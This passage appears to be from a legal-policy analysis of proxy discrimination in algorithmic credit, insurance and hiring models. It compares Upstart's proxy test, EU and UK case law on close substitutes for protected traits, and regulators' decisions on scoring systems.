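The company measures how well each variable predicts default or early repayment, then repeats the measurement within a single demographic group. It compares the two results to get a "normalized proxy score". Despite the name, a low score suggests a proxy, because it means that the variable predicts less well within the group.

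Upstart's definition is close to Prince and Schwarcz's test, but its "mostly" is more lenient than their "at least in part". In an earlier example, repayment in two zip codes differed by 8.4 points overall and by 6 points among people of the same race. About 71 percent of the difference remains when race is held constant, so the zip code would stay in the model under Upstart's definition. Prince and Schwarcz would object to the 2.4 points that disappear.

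Upstart presents the removal of close proxies as a requirement of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. That is the company's interpretation. The Act's central prohibition does not mention proxies, and under the Bureau's 2026 rule a lender who finds a close proxy by accident may keep it. The table compares three tests on variables from earlier examples, as if each test applied to all of them and nobody had a discriminatory purpose:

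| Test | High school that predicts only by revealing race | Zip code that keeps 71 percent of its predictive gap | Paternity leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 credit rule | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| California's "closely correlated" | Very likely a proxy (correlation 0.8) | Possibly a proxy (0.6) | Unclear (0.33, but every leave-taker is a man) |
| Upstart's "mostly" | Proxy | Not a proxy | Depends on whether leave predicts performance among men |

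Upstart tests variables separately from the model, so it can screen out a proxy that the model does not use yet but might learn to use. But scoring variables one at a time can miss those that act as a proxy only in combination.

A more serious weakness is that Upstart does not ask applicants for their race, but estimates it from surname and location using BISG. Errors in those estimates can make a proxy look harmless. Suppose a lender had only zip codes to estimate race, with one area 80 percent group B and the other 20 percent. East High and West High graduates differ by 8 points in repayment, entirely because of race. Graduates of the two schools who live in the same area have the same estimated race, but their repayment still differs by about 6.7 points. The school therefore seems to keep 83 percent of its predictive power and passes the test, although with accurate data it would keep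 none. Adding surnames would reduce the error, but less for Black applicants than for Hispanic or Asian ones.

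## How EU and UK courts treat close substitutes

In the European Union and the United Kingdom, a rejected applicant can win a claim of direct discrimination without showing that anyone meant to discriminate. Courts there can also treat the use of a neutral criterion as direct discrimination if the criterion is closely enough tied to a protected trait. The employer then has almost no defense, whereas in a case of indirect discrimination it can try to show that the criterion is a proportionate way to reach a legitimate aim. Age is the main exception, because employers can try to justify even direct age discrimination. Whether a variable counts as the trait therefore matters much more than in the United States, where a plaintiff usually has to prove a discriminatory purpose as well.

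Accuracy is no defense either. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums when reliable statistics supported the difference, even though, as Weerts and colleagues note, sex does help predict insurance claims. The insurers were using sex itself, but the same reasoning would apply to any substitute that a court equates with sex. The European Commission's guidelines on the ruling still allow insurers to use factors that correlate with sex, such as engine size, if those factors affect risk in their own right. This resembles Prince and Schwarcz's distinction between a variable that predicts by revealing the trait and one that predicts for another reason.

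### The "inextricable link"

The EU court treats the use of a criterion as direct discrimination when the criterion is inextricably linked to a protected trait, and the classic example is pregnancy. In *Dekker* (1990), a Dutch training center turned down Elisabeth Dekker, its preferred candidate, because she was pregnant and its insurer would not cover the cost of her absence. The court held that this was direct sex discrimination, because an employer can refuse only women for that reason. The absence of male candidates and the expense of hiring Dekker did not change the result. The US Supreme Court had reached the opposite result in *Geduldig*, reasoning that the people who are not pregnant include women as well as men.

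*Maruko* (2008) concerned marriage as a substitute for sexual orientation. A German pension fund paid survivors' pensions only to spouses, so it refused one to Tadao Maruko, whose registered male partner had died. Same-sex couples could not marry in Germany at the time. The court held that the refusal was direct discrimination if German law put registered partners in a comparable position to spouses for this pension, and it left that question to the German judges. Many unmarried people are straight, so being unmarried is a poor guide to sexual orientation, but the rule could still discriminate directly because no same-sex couple could meet its condition.

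In *Jyske Finans* (2017), the court did not accept country of birth as a substitute for ethnic origin. A Danish lender had asked a car buyer for extra proof of identity because he was born in Bosnia, outside the EU and its close partner countries. He was a Danish citizen, and the lender did not ask the same of his Danish-born partner. The court held that this was not discrimination by ethnic origin. It reasoned that country of birth is only one of several factors that determine ethnic origin, and that nobody can presume that each country has a single ethnic group.

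In *WABE* (2021), the court held that an employer's ban on all visible religious, political and philosophical signs does not discriminate directly, since anyone may have a religion or belief. But a ban on only large, conspicuous signs may discriminate directly, because some religions require a large sign such as a headscarf. Weerts and colleagues observe that such a ban also affects people who display large political signs. A rule can therefore discriminate directly even if some of the people it affects lack the protected trait.

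The court has never set a percentage at which a link becomes inextricable, and a percentage would not explain these four outcomes. Country of birth can be an excellent guide to ethnicity for some countries, but the claim based on it failed, while the pension rule could be direct discrimination even though being unmarried is a very weak guide to sexual orientation.

### Neighborhoods in Bulgaria and Denmark

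A neighborhood is nearly always an imperfect substitute for ethnic origin, but in *CHEZ* (2015) the EU court showed that a rule based on neighborhood can still be direct discrimination. A Bulgarian electricity company had mounted its meters at normal height in other districts, but about six meters above the ground in a mainly Roma district, so high that residents could hardly read them. The company said it did this because of tampering and illegal connections. The complainant ran a shop in the district and was not Roma.

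The court held that the practice would be direct discrimination if the company had introduced or kept it for reasons related to the ethnic origin of most of the residents. The shopkeeper could complain too, because she suffered the same disadvantage as her Roma neighbors. This test depends on the company's reasons, whereas the other cases depend on an inextricable link to the protected trait. Ethnic origin must have determined the decision, but the company's reasons don't have to be hostile. A bank that avoids a district because it associates the residents' ethnicity with default would fall under this rule, even if a fifth of the residents belong to another group. It is much less clear how the rule applies to a model that gives the district a low score when nobody thought about ethnicity.

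Danish housing law classifies an area as a "parallel society" if it meets at least two of four criteria, on unemployment, education, crime and income, and more than half of its residents are "immigrants and their descendants from non-Western countries". After five years in this category, the area must reduce public family housing to 40 percent of its homes by 2030. This can involve selling, demolishing or converting buildings and ending tenants' leases (de Vries and Ganty, 2026, *Race, Housing, and the Limits of EU Anti-Discrimination Law*). An area with the same social problems but without a non-Western majority is classified as "vulnerable" and does not have to make this reduction.

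Tenants in Slagelse and Copenhagen challenged the law, and the EU court ruled on December 18, 2025, in *Slagelse Almennyttige Boligselskab, Afdeling Schackenborgvænge*. It observed that the share of non-Western residents appeared to be decisive. An area where the share is 49 percent is exempt from the duty even if it meets all four social criteria, but at 51 percent it has the duty if it meets only two.

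The court then considered whether the "non-Western" category was based on ethnic origin. It repeated that nationality or country of birth alone is neutral. But the Danish category combines a person's own country of birth with their parents' countries of birth and nationalities, and with an official list of Western countries. The court held that such a combination can be based on ethnic origin, even though it covers many ethnic groups. Papers from the drafting of the law could help show whether the Danish category was.

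The final decision belonged to the Danish courts. Under the official English wording, reproduced in FRA's *CJEU Case C-417/23 / Judgment*, the law is direct discrimination if it is shown to be based on the ethnic origin of the majority of residents and to treat everyone in those areas less favorably than people in comparable areas. A higher risk of losing one's home is enough to count as less favorable treatment. In Slagelse, the landlord had used income and criminal record to choose which leases to end, but the CJEU held that how landlords choose individual leases does not affect that risk. By the same logic, a bank that used ethnicity to decide which districts got stricter checks could not defend itself by showing that the checks were based only on income.

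If the Danish courts found no direct discrimination, they would still have to consider indirect discrimination and whether the state could justify the law. The CJEU's press release, *Prohibition of discrimination* (2025), describes part of that test. The courts would have to ask whether Denmark was pursuing social cohesion consistently, given that it spared areas that differed only in having fewer non-Western residents, and weigh the tenants' right to respect for their homes.

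De Vries and Ganty thought the EU court had left very little room for a finding of no direct discrimination. On November 23, 2026, the Danish Supreme Court nevertheless found none in seven cases from Nøjsomhed, an estate in Helsingør where a housing association had ended 91 leases to keep the estate out of the strictest category. The Jerusalem Post's *Danish court backs 'ghetto law' evictions, hard line stance on immigration* reports that the judges considered the non-Western criterion neutral and not a measure of ethnic origin. The judges added that even an aim of cutting the non-Western share to 50 percent or less would not be direct discrimination, since the criterion itself was lawful. They also rejected the claim of indirect discrimination, finding nothing in the case to support it, according to Jyllands-Posten's *Højesteret* (2026).

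For now, Denmark's highest court regards the criterion as neutral, although the EU court thought it might well stand for ethnic origin. The ruling is hard to reconcile with the EU court's reasoning about combined criteria, but that court had left the classification to national judges. Frederik Waage, a Danish law professor, told Reuters that the courts had taken full advantage of their leeway. The ruling does not decide the Slagelse and Copenhagen cases, which came from a different court and concern how the law operates on other estates.

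De Vries and Ganty object more generally that no single characteristic can ever be enough under *Jyske Finans*. In practice, people do discriminate based on one feature, such as a surname, when it marks someone as belonging to a group. De Vries and Ganty warn that governments could exploit this gap, and imagine Denmark dropping the term "non-Western" and selecting the same neighborhoods by social criteria alone. The tenants would then probably have to rely on indirect discrimination, which the state could try to justify.

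### Exact correspondence in the United Kingdom

British courts use a stricter test, which began with *James v Eastleigh* (1990). Eastleigh Borough Council let people swim free at its pool once they reached state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. Mr. James and his wife were both 61, but only he had to pay. The House of Lords held that this was direct sex discrimination, because he would have swum free but for his sex. The council's wish to help pensioners was irrelevant.

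Later judges described an exact correspondence between pension age and sex in this case. Weerts and colleagues summarize the test as requiring that everyone the criterion disadvantages has the trait, though not everyone with the trait has to be disadvantaged (men over 65, for instance, swam free).

But the correspondence is exact only among people aged 60 to 64. Women under 60 also had to pay. Suppose the pool had 500 male and 500 female customers, including 50 of each sex aged 60 to 64 and 50 of each sex aged 65 or over. Having reached pension age would have a correlation of only 0.14 with sex among all the customers, but would match sex exactly among those aged 60 to 64. A court that compared all the paying customers with all the non-paying customers would have found men and women in both groups.

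The choice of comparison also mattered in *Preddy v Bull* (2013). Hotel owners who let double rooms only to married couples refused one to two men in a civil partnership. The rule also excluded unmarried straight couples, but a majority of the Supreme Court found direct discrimination by sexual orientation because only straight couples could then marry.

*Identifying direct discrimination in "proxy cases"* (Masters, 2017) describes the unsuccessful claim of Ms. Patmalniece, a Latvian woman who was refused state pension credit because of a residence test. The test did not correspond exactly to nationality, because some British citizens would also fail it, for example after a long absence.

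*Onu v Taiwo* (2016) is harder to reconcile with the one-directional version of the test. Employers had mistreated two Nigerian domestic workers who depended on them for the right to stay in the country. No British citizen could be vulnerable in that way, so everyone with this vulnerability was foreign. But the Supreme Court held that the mistreatment was not direct discrimination by nationality, partly because many foreigners in Britain have secure immigration status. Under the test as Weerts and colleagues summarise it, that should not have mattered, because it is enough that everyone with the vulnerability is foreign.

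*Coll* (2017) clarified when the exact correspondence test applies. Ms. Coll, released from a life sentence, had to live in a supervised hostel. Her family lived in London, which had several of the 94 hostels for men but none of the six for women, and she was sent to Bedford. The government argued that there was no exact correspondence, because some women did get places near home. Lady Hale replied that the test is relevant only when a court must decide whether some other criterion is "in reality a proxy for the protected characteristic". The hostels were allocated by sex, so no proxy was involved. All the women ran a greater risk than the men of living far from home, and it was enough that this had happened to Ms. Coll.

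Masters reads the test for proxies more strictly than Weerts and colleagues do. On her reading, the people who meet the criterion must be exactly the people who have the protected trait. She reconciles this with *Coll* by treating the risk itself as the disadvantage, so every member of the group must face the risk but not all of them have to suffer the result. She adds that the test is unnecessary if a manager uses a neutral criterion as a sham to get rid of women, because the real reason is then sex, however many women keep their jobs.

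### Paternity leave, penalized and rewarded

In the earlier example, 100 of an employer's 500 men and none of its 500 women had taken paternity leave. The cases point in different directions depending on what the model does with that record:

| Promotion model | Who does worse | For direct discrimination | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes off points for leave, which only men have taken | 100 men | *James*: only men lose points | *Onu*: 400 men are unaffected |
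| The same, but two women have also taken leave | 100 men and 2 women | *WABE*: a few outsiders need not matter | *Patmalniece*: no exact correspondence |
| Adds points for leave, which only men can take | 400 men and 500 women | *Preddy*: no woman can qualify | The group that misses out is mixed |

The men's case is strongest in the first row. Even on Masters's reading, they could argue that every man risked losing points if he became a father, while no woman did. But the second row is closer to British practice, because a woman whose wife gives birth can take paternity leave. If judges insist on an exact correspondence, those two women are enough to make this indirect discrimination, even though 98 percent of the people who lose points are men. An EU court would have more freedom to disregard the two women.

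Whether a model that rewards paternity leave discriminates directly depends on whom the court compares. Among all employees, most men miss out on the extra points, just like the women. Among employees who have recently had a child, fathers can earn the points and mothers cannot, so the case looks like *Preddy*, and a mother could argue that she would have qualified but for her sex. This argument is weaker if the rules let some women take paternity leave. She could still claim indirect discrimination, since 20 percent of the men and virtually none of the women get the points, but the employer could then try to justify awarding them.

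If an employer deducted the same number of points for maternity leave, the fathers would find it harder to show that they were treated worse than women. But the mothers would have a strong claim of their own, because unfavorable treatment related to maternity leave is sex discrimination under EU law.

### A two-part test for models

Weerts and colleagues, a group of computer scientists and lawyers, turned this case law into a two-part test for algorithms in 2024. A claimant must first show capacity, meaning that at least one of the model's inputs is inextricably linked to a protected trait. The claimant must then show use, meaning that the input significantly influenced the outcome and left the claimant worse off, though it need not have been the only or main cause.

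For the first part, Weerts and colleagues suggest asking whether the person would have met the criterion but for the trait. A woman would not be pregnant but for her sex, and a gay couple barred from marrying could say they would be married but for their orientation. Weerts and colleagues conclude that direct discrimination requires a deterministic relationship between trait and criterion, while a probabilistic one is enough for indirect discrimination, though they acknowledge that no court has said this explicitly. On their view, the words "husband" and "wife" in census records almost certainly qualify as substitutes for sex, but birth in Laos probably does not qualify as one for race, even if everyone in a small dataset who was born there is Asian.

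The "but for" question can give a different answer from exact correspondence, because it concerns the claimant rather than everyone the criterion affects. Suppose landlords steered a group B family into the north of a town. The family could truthfully say that it would live in the south but for its race, even though a third of the people in the north belong to group A. If that were enough, using a great many zip codes would count as direct discrimination. The requirement of a deterministic link is meant to prevent this, but it fits some of the cases only loosely. For example, a Muslim woman may wear a headscarf because of her religion, but many other Muslim women don't wear one.

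An input that is inextricably linked to a protected trait must still be a reason for the decision, not just part of the background. Weerts and colleagues give the example of a woman who works at a women-only gym and is dismissed for stealing from a bag in the changing room. She could not have stolen from it without access to the women's changing room, but the reason for her dismissal was the theft. Suppose instead that an employer's model requires 70 points for promotion. If a man scores 68 with his paternity leave on file and 72 without it, the leave decided the outcome. If the leave only moved his score from 60 to 60.1, he would struggle to show that its influence was significant.

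Weerts and colleagues present this as the clearest route to a successful claim, not as a complete definition of direct discrimination. A model that passes could still discriminate directly, for example through the biased judgments of people involved. They describe the EU court's approach as intuitive and sometimes inconsistent, and note that neither EU nor UK courts treat "but for" as the whole test. They also acknowledge Kohler-Hausmann and Hu's objection to treating race and sex as separate causes.

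### Joint proxies and the problem of proof

The hardest question they leave open is how far courts will accept joint proxies. They expect judges to accept at least simple ones, such as having attended a former boys' school before it admitted girls. The EU court's Danish judgment, a year and a half later, partly supports this. It accepted that several criteria, each neutral alone, can together amount to ethnic origin. But the Danish parliament had put those criteria into a named category, and all of them concerned where people or their parents came from. A model's combination of browsing habits has no name or drafting history linking it to sex.

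Joint proxies also make influence harder to test. An auditor can delete the word "women's" from a résumé and see whether the score rises, but can't remove the traces of gender from someone's writing style without changing other things.

These tests require access to the model, which a rejected applicant does not have. To prove an exact correspondence, the man who took paternity leave would need to know that the model used his leave, how much it mattered, and whether any women lost points for the same reason. The employer has this information. EU law shifts the burden of proof to the employer once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, but those facts may be the hardest for the claimant to get.

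Data protection law gives applicants limited help in detecting proxies. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract after an automated credit check. The EU court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how her data had produced the result. If the company invokes trade secrets, a court or regulator must examine the information and balance the interests. Such an explanation could show applicants which inputs counted against them, but it would not normally show how the model treated everyone else, which the tests for a proxy require.

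### Decisions about real algorithms

European courts and regulators have ruled on several scoring systems, but the best-known decisions did not require them to decide when a substitute is close enough to a protected trait. In 2018, Finland's equality tribunal found that the lender Svea Ekonomi had directly discriminated against a man shopping online by refusing him credit, and it backed its order with a conditional fine of €100,000. The lender's statistical model gave lower scores to men than to women and to Finnish speakers than to Swedish speakers, and also used age and place of residence. Because the model used these traits openly, the "but for" question was easy to answer, and the company acknowledged that he would have received the credit if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker.

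In 2020, a court in Bologna ruled on an imperfect substitute for trade union activity. Deliveroo's ranking system gave riders less access to shifts if they had missed a booked session or canceled it late for any reason, including to join a strike. Because Italian law protects trade union activity as a form of belief, the court found indirect discrimination against the strikers, which did not require Deliveroo to know who had been on strike.

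In 2021, the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million over its handling of childcare benefits. One violation was using applicants' nationality as an indicator in a system that selected risky applications. A claim under the EU's race directive would have been harder because, under *Jyske Finans*, nationality alone does not establish ethnic origin. The authority could instead treat the use of nationality as improper and discriminatory processing of personal data.

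### Postcodes and car insurance in Britain

The closest British parallel to the American debate about zip codes concerns car insurance. In *Discriminatory pricing*, the consumer charity Citizens Advice estimated that people of color may be paying £250 a year more than white people, and called the difference an "ethnicity penalty". Its researchers had found higher average prices in areas with large communities of color. According to a press release on Wired-Gov, they analyzed 18,000 insurance costs, and crime, deprivation, road accidents and population density could not account for the gap.

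Insurers replied that they do not use ethnicity. Insurance Post's *Citizens Advice sounds alarm on car insurance ethnicity penalty* quotes an industry statement that two people of different ethnicities in the same postcode pay the same premium if everything else about them is the same. Citizens Advice agrees that everyone in a postcode pays the higher price. This is a good answer to a claim of direct discrimination in Britain, because white residents also pay the higher price, so postcode does not correspond exactly to ethnicity. But a claim of indirect discrimination already assumes that the insurer applies the same rule to everyone, so the insurers' reply does not answer it.

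The Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator, then investigated the issue in a research note by Barakov, Barrett and colleagues, *Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England and Wales*. *FCA Links Car Insurance 'Ethnicity Penalty' To Claims Rates* (Croucher, 2025) reports that the regulator accepted that drivers in some areas with larger minority populations could be paying more, but attributed this in most cases to higher claims costs. The note does not rule on whether any insurer broke the law.

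Higher claims costs in a postcode would do much to justify higher prices there if someone sued for indirect discrimination. They do not show whether the postcode predicts claims only because of traffic and theft, which affect every driver in the area, or partly because it reveals who lives there. An insurer that has never recorded ethnicity can't separate these explanations without collecting or estimating that data.
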